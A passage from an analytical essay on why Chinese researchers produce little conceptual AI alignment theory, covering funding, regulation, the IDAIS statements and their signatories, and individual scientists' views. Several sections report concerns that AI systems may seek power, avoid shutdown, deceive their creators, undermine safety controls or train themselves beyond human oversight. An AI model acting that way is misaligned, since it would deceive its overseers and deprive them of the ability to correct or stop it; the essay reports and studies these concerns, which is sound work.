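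Universities have also paid directly for publications. Wei Quan, Bikun Chen and Fei Shu examined the reward policies of 100 Chinese universities in *Publish or Impoverish* (2017) and found that by 2016 the first author of a paper in *Nature* or *Science* received about $44,000 on average. In 2020 the education and science ministries told universities to end such payments and rely less on paper counts, but promotion committees still need some way to compare candidates.

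Western academics face similar pressure, which weakens this explanation. A young professor in California cannot win promotion with forum posts either, and Western universities produced little of the early theory. The West had more of it partly because people like Yudkowsky could work outside universities. Promotion rules may explain why Chinese academics avoid informal theory, but the absence of theorists elsewhere in China is better explained by a lack of jobs and donors, as the ecosystem hypothesis proposes.

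Theory can also pass peer review when it contains theorems. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., NeurIPS 2021) proves that in a wide class of environments, most goals make it optimal to keep one's options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. A paper like this counts towards promotion in Beijing as much as anywhere. If promotion rules were the main obstacle, Chinese academics would still write theory of this kind, and only the informal arguments would be missing. Senior professors like Yao, who have no promotion left to seek, would also write more of it than their junior colleagues.

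### What the state pays for

Chinese state funding favours applied work. Basic research received about 6.8% of the country's research and development spending in 2023, compared with roughly 15% in the United States. The 2017 national AI plan aimed for a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan a year by 2030. SCSP notes that the more recent "AI+" initiative, which is meant to spread AI throughout the economy, targets adoption rates above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 for AI agents and next-generation smart devices.

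Local government matters too, because cities and provinces supply AI firms with offices, some computing power and access to officials. Graylin and colleagues report that superiors assess regional leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. A paper on the shutdown problem seems unlikely to help a leader on any of these measures, except perhaps innovation.

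The Chinese state funds abstract work, including much pure mathematics. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main funder of basic research, has a major programme on explainable and general AI methods that covers the principles behind deep learning. The obstacle may therefore be less a general dislike of theory than the lack of a suitable funding category, since conceptual alignment theory falls between computer science, mathematics and philosophy. Records of rejected applications would help to show this. If few researchers apply, lack of interest becomes the more likely explanation.

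State priorities can change. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, argues that Chinese policymakers came to believe climate change was serious after a turning point in the late 2000s, and that AI safety likewise has to become a domestic priority instead of a foreign demand. On his account, officials' beliefs helped drive climate policy, so belief and state priorities interact. A large Chinese funding call for alignment theory would be one way to separate the two for AI. If state priorities were the main cause of the gap, the call would quickly attract good proposals from researchers already in China, even if they were no more worried about AI risk than before.

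### Rules that decide what safety staff do

China's content rules have a more direct effect, because they give safety teams a list of tasks. China Media Project describes standards that the internet regulator issued in March 2025. They list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. A developer must filter its training data and write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every type of content and language the service supports, and update the bank at least monthly. No company can legally launch a public model until it has filed the model with the regulator and met these standards.

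A safety team under these rules spends its time each month writing questions, checking answers and repairing filters, so its members become good at controlling a model's output. CAICT similarly observed in its 2025 report that Chinese safety tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones tend to emphasise the most serious risks and malicious intentions.

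China's 2023 regulations on generative AI exempt institutions that develop the technology without offering it to the public, so a university mathematician doesn't have to maintain a question bank. If content rules were the main cause, theory would be scarce at companies but noticeably more common at universities and institutes without a public product. The rules probably explain what Chinese safety engineers study better than they explain why so few academics write theory.

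### A later start

Chinese researchers encountered the Western arguments about extreme AI risk late. Yudkowsky published his first long treatment of the problem in 2001, but *Superintelligence* did not appear in Chinese until 2015, and Concordia AI began work in 2020. Loss of control first appeared explicitly in a Chinese AI safety framework in 2024. Training students and building an audience for a new field takes time, so some delay is unsurprising.

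The dates do not fit the explanation that China is behind only because it started later. Within about eleven years of Yudkowsky's 2001 paper, a very small number of Western theorists had set out several of the field's central ideas, including Omohundro's account of why AI systems would seek resources and Armstrong's first proposal for making a system indifferent to shutdown. Eleven years after the Chinese edition of *Superintelligence*, China has produced little such theory, although it has many more AI researchers than the early Western field had members.

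Other people have already made the easy arguments, so a latecomer has a harder time contributing than the pioneers did. A Chinese researcher who reads English can cite Omohundro, and restating his argument in Chinese would hardly count as a contribution. To produce new work, a researcher must master two decades of debate, much of it in long comment threads full of private jargon. If this version of the hypothesis is right, Chinese alignment theory will grow steadily as more people learn the material, and other countries that started late will also have little conceptual theory, whatever their researchers think of the risk.

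### Distance from the most advanced models

Chinese developers work with weaker hardware. Practitioners at the Shanghai conference told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading international ones, and Chinese companies still train their best models largely on advanced Nvidia hardware accessed through partners abroad. This leaves less computing power for safety experiments. Researchers outside the leading American companies also cannot inspect those companies' unreleased models, which may be the first to show new kinds of misbehaviour.

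Distance from the frontier is a weak direct explanation for the missing theory. *Corrigibility* appeared in 2015, before anything like today's models existed. A shortage of chips should push researchers towards work that needs only pen and paper. If distance mattered mainly because it restricted experiments, China would produce mostly theory, but the Chinese papers on Cognitive Revolution's list are mostly empirical.

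Distance from the most capable systems could still matter by shaping beliefs, as Xu suggested. People who work with those systems see unsettling behaviour first, and some draw conclusions about what stronger systems might do. On this view, worry should spread first among developers at China's most advanced companies, and theory should follow as their models improve. There are some early signs of this worry. Thorbecke mentions a warning that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy", in a DeepSeek paper co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Zhipu, another leading developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, and its staff may soon have to ask how to control a system that trains itself.

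## What Chinese scientists have signed

Senior Chinese scientists have signed warnings about extreme AI risk since 2023, though worry about it may be new at China's leading AI companies. The longest series of warnings comes from IDAIS, whose participants discuss AI risk for several days before agreeing on a text. At three of the first four meetings, they then took the text straight to officials or other policymakers.

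### Five statements in three years

The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit. CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley, published the text in English and Chinese in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories wrote that they "believe AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese version is slightly stronger because it uses *jiang* (将), which normally means "will", where the English uses "may". The ambiguity of *anquan* does not affect this sentence, because the Chinese text refers to a risk to humanity's survival and, just before that, to AI systems escaping human control entirely.

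The signatories asked governments to require registration of all models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits. They wanted "red lines" that no AI system may cross, and immediate shutdown of any system that did. They also called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and on governments to fund academic and nonprofit safety research in at least the same proportion. Four of the 19 signatories worked in mainland China: Yao, Zeng Yi, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhang Hongjiang. Zhang Ya-Qin is a former president of the search company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua, and Zhang Hongjiang was the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute. So these four were asking for the kind of nonprofit funding that China lacks, though not specifically for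 theory.

In Beijing in March 2024, the signatories said that unsafe AI could pose catastrophic or even existential risks within our lifetimes. They compared the situation to the Cold War, when scientists and governments worked together to prevent nuclear catastrophe. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, they proposed banning AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The warnings about power-seeking and deception closely match what Western theorists such as Omohundro and Hubinger had argued years earlier. The Chinese signatories thus endorsed some conclusions of conceptual alignment theory, whether or not they had read it.

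Thirteen of the 24 Beijing signatories worked in mainland China. All four from the first meeting signed again. The other nine were:

- Xue Lan of Tsinghua
- Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs
- Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan of BAAI
- Yang Yaodong, who runs an alignment laboratory at Peking University
- Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu
- Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok
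- Tian Tian, chief executive of the AI company RealAI
- Tian Suning, an investor

In the Venice statement of September 2024, signatories warned that either loss of control or misuse of AI "could lead to catastrophic outcomes", as Futurism reported. IT-Online reports that participants thought highly capable AI was likely to arrive in the coming decades and could arrive imminently. Someone who expected such systems in 2050 and someone who expected them the next year could both accept that range. The signatories proposed emergency agreements between national safety authorities, a framework in which developers provide safety guarantees, and more research on how to verify those guarantees.

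The Venice list has 31 names, 11 of them from mainland China. Yao, Xue, Fu, Zeng, Zhang Hongjiang, Wang and Yang Yaodong had signed before. The new signatories were He Tianxing of Tsinghua, Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist. Zhang Ya-Qin took part but is not on the list, though another IDAIS page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, marks him as a signatory. Counting him would bring the mainland total to 12.

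In the statement from the Shanghai meeting of July 2025, the signatories wrote that some existing AI systems "demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* points out that earlier IDAIS statements had placed the risks largely in the future. The signatories also cited growing evidence that future systems "may deceive humans and escape our control". They called for mandatory safety tests and monitoring, red lines that an international body could help to verify, and research on AI that is safe by design rather than repaired afterwards. Of the demands in the five statements, the one for safe-by-design research is the closest to a request for conceptual alignment theory, because researchers would have to work out what makes a design safe.

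Fifteen of the 32 Shanghai signatories worked in mainland China, the most at any of the first four meetings. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Fu, Xue, Tian Tian, He and Lu had signed before. The eight new signatories were Xu Wei of Tsinghua, Fu Jie of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Pan Xudong and the politics scholar Gao Qiqi of Fudan University, Zhu Yibo of the AI developer Stepfun, Brian Tse of Concordia AI, and Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank.

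Unlike the earlier statements, the one signed in London in April 2026 is mostly about people who use AI to attack others. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the signatories, and Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text. The signatories predicted that within a year, individuals and groups with minimal resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. They warned that AI might soon allow many more people to attempt biological attacks that "would cause mass casualties and overwhelm healthcare systems". They asked for tests before release, delays for dangerous models under a legal agreement rather than voluntary promises, identity checks on users of the most capable hacking models, and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.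 Loss of control comes up only near the end, as one of the "broader set of risks ahead".

The London statement is therefore weak evidence about whether Chinese scientists fear losing control of AI. A perfectly obedient AI system would still help a terrorist, so someone who fears only misuse has little reason to work on alignment theory. The statements from Oxford, Beijing and Shanghai are more relevant because they describe systems that evade human control. The London statement's focus on misuse does not necessarily mean that the signatories had stopped worrying about such systems. Hacking by AI had become urgent by April 2026, and governments that distrust each other may find it easier to cooperate against terrorists than to limit their own most advanced systems.

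### Twenty-five people

The table counts signatories by where their listed employer is, so it leaves out Chinese researchers at foreign universities.

| Meeting | All signatories | In mainland China | Signing for the first time | Signed before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | 19 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Beijing, 2024 | 24 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Venice, 2024 | 31 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 32 | 15 | 8 | 7 |

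The 43 Chinese signatures on these four lists come from 25 people. Eleven of them signed more than once and account for 29 of the signatures. Yao signed all four, Zeng, Fu, Xue and the two Zhangs signed three each, and Wang, Yang Yaodong, Tian Tian, He and Lu signed two each. The London signatures of Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin bring the total to 45, still from 25 people.

Not all of the 25 are scientists. Fu is a diplomat, Tian Suning is an investor, and Xue and Gao study policy and politics. The scientists come from a small number of institutions, mainly Tsinghua, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhipu, ByteDance and Stepfun are represented, but nobody on the four lists gave DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba or Huawei as an employer. The lists show that some leading Chinese computer scientists are concerned about extreme risk, but the group is too small and too senior to show how common that concern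 is.

### Statements outside IDAIS

Some of the same people signed other statements. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". Four of the first 50 signatories are scientists at institutions in mainland China: Zhang Ya-Qin and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute. The first 50 include many of the best-known signatories, so the Chinese share of the whole list may differ. Another early signatory was Alvin Wang Graylin, then China president of the Taiwanese electronics company HTC. He later reported that loss of control was largely absent from Chinese laboratories' priorities.

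In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a more demanding text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. According to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin both signed. The statement has since received 71,390 signatures. The organisers promoted it mainly through Western names. Their announcement, Hardin's (2026) *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, mentions Prince Harry and Steve Bannon but no Chinese signatory.

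The two Chinese signatures are evidence against the claim that people in China have not absorbed the idea of superintelligence, at least where leading scientists are concerned. But Russell, who also signed, described the text as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", so Yao and Zhang may not have meant anything more drastic.

Several others have signed more than one kind of warning. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes that Zeng also signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI models. The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists Tang Jie and Brian Tse among the initial signatories. The call's signatories urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, because many experts expect human control to become harder to maintain. In April 2026, Xue and other Chinese and American scholars issued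 a joint warning about existential risk in Washington, at an event chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026).

### How much a signature reveals

Yao has signed such texts at every IDAIS meeting and has also backed a ban on superintelligence. A prominent scientist risks looking foolish in front of colleagues each time he signs, so he would have little reason to keep doing it if he privately thought extinction from AI was absurd. Repeated signatures also make it less likely that he was only being polite.

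Some of the demands would also burden China. The Oxford signatories wanted registration to cover open-source copies of powerful models, and the London signatories said delays were particularly important for open-weight models, which can't be recalled once people have downloaded them. Most of China's best-known models are open-weight. The proposal to spend a third of research budgets on safety would hurt any company trying to catch up with American rivals. Signatories who only wanted to look responsible could have chosen much milder demands.

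It is harder to judge how much each signatory risked by signing. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin are near the end of very successful careers, so signing an IDAIS statement will not hurt their chances of promotion. Junior signatories may even have gained from signing. He Tianxing and Xu Wei both work at the Tsinghua institute that Yao leads and at his Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which co-hosted the 2025 meeting. Their signatures are therefore not fully independent of Yao's, though they may well share his fears.

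The signatories were not at odds with their government. After the Beijing meeting they met senior officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement, according to IDAIS. Zhang Ya-Qin, quoted in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), said that many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements as a reference for their policies. Concordia AI reports that the day after the Shanghai meeting ended, Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference and argued that humans should always control AI. A statement in favour of human control was therefore safe to sign. Supporting a ban on superintelligence was bolder, given how hard China is pushing AI development, but a ban would also slow the American companies that lead the field.

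Some signatories also have a professional interest in the subject. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Yao, Xue and Fu as policy entrepreneurs, people who work to put an issue on the government's agenda. All three gained prominent roles in the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. They may well have taken up this work out of sincere concern, but once they had, more attention to extreme risk also meant more influence for them.

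A signature is weaker evidence of worry the more readily unworried people would also sign. In an invented example, half the Chinese scientists invited to a meeting are seriously worried about extreme risk, and 90% of the worried ones and 60% of the others would sign a moderate statement. A signature then raises the chance that a given scientist is worried from 50% to 60%. If only 30% of the worried and 3% of the others would sign a bolder text, a signature on that text raises the chance to 91%. The two signatures on the superintelligence ban could therefore be better evidence than a dozen on the Venice statement. Not signing a bold text reveals little, since most of the worried scientists in the example don't sign it either.

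IDAIS participants were not a random sample, because the organisers had reasons to invite people who already took the subject seriously. The organisers do not seem to have required everyone who came to sign. IDAIS lists Zhou Bowen, whose Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted the 2025 meeting, as a prominent attendee but not as a signatory. He may have disagreed with something in the text, or, as the head of a large state-backed laboratory, he may have felt less free to sign than a professor would. He does sit on the steering committee of *Singapore Consensus 2026*, where Casper and Mindermann state that contributors speak for themselves, not for their organisations.

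Joint statements are also a poor way to compare Chinese and Western beliefs, because both sides negotiate and sign the same text. If the Western participants in Venice thought AI had a 20% chance of causing extinction and the Chinese participants thought 2%, both groups could still have agreed to the phrase "catastrophic outcomes". The drafters would probably have removed any figure or date that either side disputed.

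The exact wording of these statements is weak evidence of what the signatories believe. The English text of the London statement has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake", while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Most signatories presumably agreed with the general message and did not check every figure in both languages. The difference between "may" and "will" in the Oxford statement could be a similar slip.

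Many of the demands also make sense to people who think a catastrophe is unlikely. A 1% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people means an expected 80 million deaths, more than enough to make it a global priority. Someone who accepts that figure might support audits and red lines as modest precautions while being 99% confident that the catastrophe will never happen.

In July 2025, Wei Kai, who directs CAICT's AI institute, and his colleague Hu Naying signed the Shanghai statement on deception and loss of control. Four months later, CAICT published a ranking that put loss of control at medium-to-low priority. The two documents don't contradict each other, though Wei and Hu may have had no part in the ranking or may have disagreed with it.

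Zhipu shows how little signing a statement binds a company. Its chief executive signed the Beijing statement, which drew a red line against AI that improves itself autonomously. Its chief scientist, Tang, signed in Venice and joined the later call for red lines. The company now wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Perhaps Zhipu would keep people in charge of that process and so respect the red line, but its leaders' signatures have not kept it away from the kind of research that the red line was meant to restrict.

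The signatories also had a diplomatic reason to sign. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares IDAIS to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 onwards and contributed to several arms-control treaties. Chinese and American scientists might sign mainly to keep talking to colleagues in the other country. Their signatures would show that they wanted cooperation on AI risk, but they could hold a wide range of views about how large the risk is.

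The IDAIS statements are good evidence that at least a small group of leading Chinese scientists consider extreme risk real and worth preventing, but much weaker evidence that these scientists think it as likely or urgent as their Western co-signatories do. Step 1 of the argument for the ecosystem hypothesis depends on the second claim.

### Who convened the meetings and paid for them

The first dialogue had four official conveners, two from the West (Bengio and Russell) and two from China (Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin). Its organisers were mostly Western. FAR AI, an American safety nonprofit, ran the meeting with Russell's centre and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) states that the purpose included preventing worst-case outcomes such as human extinction, so extinction was already part of the organisers'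 plan and the Chinese participants did not have to raise it.

Since then the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, has run the series. In Venice it partnered with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank founded by the billionaire investor Nicolas Berggruen, and in London with an AI governance programme at Oxford University. Chinese institutions had a larger role in Shanghai, where Yao's institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted the meeting. Contacts continue between meetings. Tsinghua IIIS reports that Heide led a delegation to Tsinghua in March 2026 for talks with Yao and others.

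The Safe AI Forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. IDAIS's pages name the hosts of the meetings but not the donors, so readers can't tell from them how much of the cost Western philanthropists covered. The connection to the donors behind Western alignment theory is clearest for the first meeting, because Open Philanthropy had funded both FAR AI and Russell's centre. The groups behind the two open letters have similar funding ties. Open Philanthropy has given millions of dollars to the Center for AI Safety, and much of the Future of Life Institute's wealth came from a cryptocurrency donation by Vitalik Buterin, who also gave to MIRI.

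The ecosystem helped produce the statements that supporters of the ecosystem hypothesis cite as evidence of shared fears, which is a problem for the hypothesis. Western charities chose whom to invite, suggested much of the subject matter and brought Chinese scientists together with people who had worried about extinction for years. Some of the Chinese participants may have become more worried as a result. Others may have been worried all along and only needed an occasion to say so in public. Both groups would have signed the same statements, so the signatures can't be used to tell them apart.

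The meetings also suggest that Western funders and organisers can reach Chinese scientists when they have a willing Chinese partner. These meetings produced policy statements, and IDAIS did not set out to produce theory. A donor who wanted Chinese alignment theory might be able to fund it through a Chinese partner too, though paying for a four-day meeting is much simpler than employing someone for several years.

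For comparison, Chinese bodies have organised a joint text of their own, a set of AI safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about how their models work. CAICT and an industry alliance later released an updated version with 22 signatories in Shanghai, within days of the IDAIS statement. Concordia AI notes that the update added a promise to prevent safety and security risks "in frontier fields" but did not define those risks. The comparison isn't exact, because companies are more cautious than professors. Chinese organisers can also be more explicit. In the same month as the update, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released a risk framework that covers deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. But that framework is guidance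 from two organisations that were already concerned, whereas the commitments needed the agreement of 22 companies.

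## What individual Chinese scientists say

A joint statement contains only what all its signatories could accept, but in a speech or an interview a scientist decides whether to raise extreme AI risk, which danger to name and how to explain it.

### Andrew Yao

Yao became known for his work on the mathematics of computing. According to *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025), he moved to the United States in 1967, won the Turing Award in 2000 and came to Tsinghua in 2004. He runs a Tsinghua institute and the university's College of AI, and graduates of his undergraduate programme, the Yao Class, have gone on to some of China's leading AI start-ups. He could start a new line of research more easily than almost anyone else in China.

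Yao Qizhi was already discussing alignment in June 2023, when he shared a stage in Beijing with Stuart Russell. He thought people had problems of their own to solve before they considered how to control AI, according to Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023).

Yao's best-known warning, that "we are going to be eliminated" if we do nothing, came at the Shanghai conference of July 2024. In the fuller quotation, which Singer and colleagues take from the conference's website, he names "the nature of the computer" and malicious people as possible causes. The first is close to loss of control, and the second is misuse. He said there was "absolutely no question" about the outcome if people did nothing, but he gave no date and did not say how likely people were to act in time. The remark therefore doesn't show how likely he thinks extinction is.

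Yao made more ordinary points at the same conference. *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder* (Sun, 2024) reports his complaint about data security and his estimate that AI could raise world output from $100 trillion to $1,000 trillion if it made everyone ten times as efficient.

In June 2025 Yao named deception as a mechanism of AI risk. MIRI quotes him as saying that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people" and as calling for attention to "existential risks". The quotations come from a *South China Morning Post* report of 24 June, so the English wording may be the newspaper's. As quoted, his claim is stronger than most Western theory. Hubinger and his co-authors argued in 2019 that training could produce a deceptive system under certain conditions, whereas Yao treats sufficient intelligence as enough. He may have been simplifying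 for his audience.

A month later he told the Chinese business news service Yicai that AGI was arriving faster than expected, and that safety matters more for AI than for traditional algorithms because AI lacks theoretical guarantees. Such guarantees exist for the millionaires' problem, which he posed in 1982, in which two people want to learn who is richer without revealing how much they own. Cryptographers can prove that, under stated assumptions, a protocol for doing this leaks nothing except the answer. Nobody can prove anything comparable about a large language model. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody has written an exact definition of what it ought to do. Work to supply such definitions and proofs would count as conceptual alignment theory.

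Yao's own proposals are less specific. In the Yicai interview he called for better safety governance and recommended Shanghai as an international centre for it. He supports more demanding measures, such as audits, red lines and a ban on superintelligence, in joint texts. The most recent of these, signed in London in April 2026, focuses on misuse.

### Other computer scientists who give warnings

Zeng Yi has given the fullest explanation of why a superintelligence might be dangerous. He told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. "We haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind," he said, and he thought giving it such reasons might take decades. In a 2024 interview with Concordia AI, he compared how a superintelligence would see people to how people see ants. On this view, a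 machine could kill people without being hostile to them, just as most people who destroy an anthill have nothing against ants.

Zeng has made similar arguments in China. In an interview with the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* (沈, 2023), he explained why he had signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. He said that companies were rushing to build large models, that few of them discussed how to prevent the risks, and that a potential risk could become real within weeks. He thought that six months was too short and that AI might be a more urgent problem than climate change. In April 2026, on the Washington panel with Senator Sanders, he said there was still no practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

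In a December 2025 lecture, Zhang Ya-Qin predicted that truly autonomous AGI would take another 15 to 20 years. He said it requires successive breakthroughs in what he calls information, physical and biological intelligence, the last of which includes brain-computer interfaces. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, he also warned that the threat of people using AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks had risen from "low" to "medium". He said that deception by models was becoming more prominent, and that AI agents that deal mainly with one another would create unpredictable cascading risks. Because he expects autonomous AGI to take so long, he may see no hurry to develop alignment theory.

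Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, worries about AI that improves itself. In a keynote speech at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, he said that AI already showed some ability to do this, and that once it took charge of its own training, it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also warned that companies and countries that rush to deploy AI gain a temporary advantage but weaken human oversight. Safety took up one slide of his talk, and Concordia AI notes that he had not previously spoken in public about the safety of the most advanced AI.

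Huang Tiejun, the chairman of BAAI, has been writing about superhuman AI since 2015, when he imagined in an article a "superbrain" that could work without rest, cooperate on any scale and improve itself. He was mostly hopeful, but admitted that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on Huang, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, reports that Huang signed the 2023 pause letter but argued in 2025 for stronger defences instead of slower progress. He has consistently expected AGI in about 2045 and hopes that it will act as a guardian of human civilisation.

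Zhou is mainly concerned that safety is falling behind capability. His "45-degree law" holds that the two should advance equally, so that a graph of one against the other is a diagonal line. In 2025 he added a five-level scale for AGI. He thinks systems at the fourth level, which outperform 99% of human experts in many fields, should be able to reflect on their own conduct and improve it. The law specifies how much safety is needed but does not explain how a catastrophe would happen without it.

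None of these six scientists gave a probability of extinction in the remarks above. Zhang Ya-Qin and Huang both expect AGI in the 2040s, and Yao says only that it is coming faster than expected. All six clearly accept that extreme risk exists, but their speeches reveal little more than their signatures do about how likely they think it is.

### Policy scholars

Scholars of policy and law usually discuss who should manage the risk, and say less about how a machine would cause it. On the Washington panel where Zeng spoke about superintelligence itself, Xue Lan complained that international agreements on AI were "fragmented" and less effective than they should be. His concern with human control dates back to at least 2021, when the government advisory body he chaired published a set of ethical norms, including the principle that AI should always remain under human control.

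Fu Ying, the former diplomat, wrote in the *South China Morning Post* in February 2025 that the leading AI powers should cooperate on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry. She disagreed with Bengio about open models, accepting that they may be easier to misuse but arguing that their transparency helps people find problems. Her colleague Xiao Qian wrote in 2025 about the need to "address the existential risks of AI". In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao identified misuse by terrorists and criminals as the most promising subject for talks between the two governments.

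Fu leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and Xiao is its deputy director, but the centre's website also carries a more sceptical essay. The essay describes "existential risks" as a term that the United States favours, much as Europe favours "ethics". It says the term draws attention to Silicon Valley's most advanced systems and makes American companies both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. The essay includes superintelligent takeover among the risks that could be greatest, alongside mass unemployment and discrimination, but argues that nobody can settle how to rank them because AI has no measurable indicators like those for climate change.

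Concern has also spread to legal scholars outside this circle. Two groups that draft proposals for a national AI law, one of them at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, published articles in 2026 that discuss extreme risks, including loss of control.

The views of diplomats and lawyers are less relevant than those of computer scientists to why China produces little conceptual alignment theory, because nobody would expect a diplomat or a lawyer to work out why an AI system might resist shutdown. However, one philosopher, Nick Bostrom, contributed a good deal to Western theory.

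### Those who seem less worried

Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, can seem sceptical of extreme AI risk. In 2022 he dismissed the risk that people would misuse AI to create weapons and spoke mainly about deepfake fraud. But he told the same audience that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that engineers cannot reliably control how neural networks behave, which is a much milder problem than a system that nobody can shut down.

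But he also accepts the extreme version. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he has said that people will lose control of machines that surpass them in intelligence, and that AI with "subjective consciousness" could have catastrophic consequences. By "subjective consciousness" he probably meant having long-term goals and the ability to plan strategically. He also sees a basic conflict between intelligence and obedience, because a machine needs some freedom to be intelligent. His warnings suit his commercial interests, since he is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products.

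The essay covers Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo because they are among the most vocal Chinese scientists on safety. Speeches like theirs are unlikely to reveal outright disbelief, because a scientist who finds the idea of extinction absurd has little reason to give a talk about it. Statements by the people who build China's most advanced models are more likely to reveal it, because those people have to discuss the future of AI whether or not they fear it.

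Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, rarely speaks in public, but a transcript of a long meeting with investors in May 2026 leaked that July. 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, report that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed the contents as genuine. 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) cautions that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the transcript, that software had transcribed and edited the recording, and that the text did not distinguish between speakers. The general argument is probably reliable, but individual phrases may not be.

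In the transcript, Liang describes AI progress as a staircase in which models have learned to reason step by step and are now learning to act as agents. The next step is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its initial training. According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), he expects a model will then be able to develop its own successor, a stage he calls the singularity. He also says DeepSeek will release even its strongest models openly, because he sees no advantage in keeping them closed.

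Zheng had warned about almost the same step, when AI takes over its own training. Anyone who shared his fear would see at least one advantage in a closed model, because its developer can withdraw it. When Liang talks about "restraint" (克制), as he often does, he means restraint in business. DeepSeek could charge more, but it sets its prices to recover its hardware costs in ten months, and Liang believes that sharing the benefits makes the company more likely to achieve AGI. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, likewise contrasts Liang's pursuit of an ultimate goal with the pursuit of short-term gains.

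虎嗅网's outline of the meeting has headings for the company's vision, technical plans, commercial strategy, computing power and management, but none for safety. The omission is weak evidence about Liang's beliefs, because investors had come to hear about the business. He also co-wrote the DeepSeek paper that called the behaviour of AI agents "untrustworthy".

Xiao writes that Liang and Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, have both recently discussed AGI in public and emphasised safety evaluation and responsible deployment. This summary is second-hand, and signs of agreement help the essay's case for cooperation between governments. Tang has signed calls for red lines, yet Zhipu wants its next model to train itself. Tencent's chief AI scientist also calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. Developers can see self-improvement as the next engineering task without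 denying extreme risk, but those who do are less likely than Zheng to think that it needs a theory of what could go wrong.

### Whether their conduct matches their words

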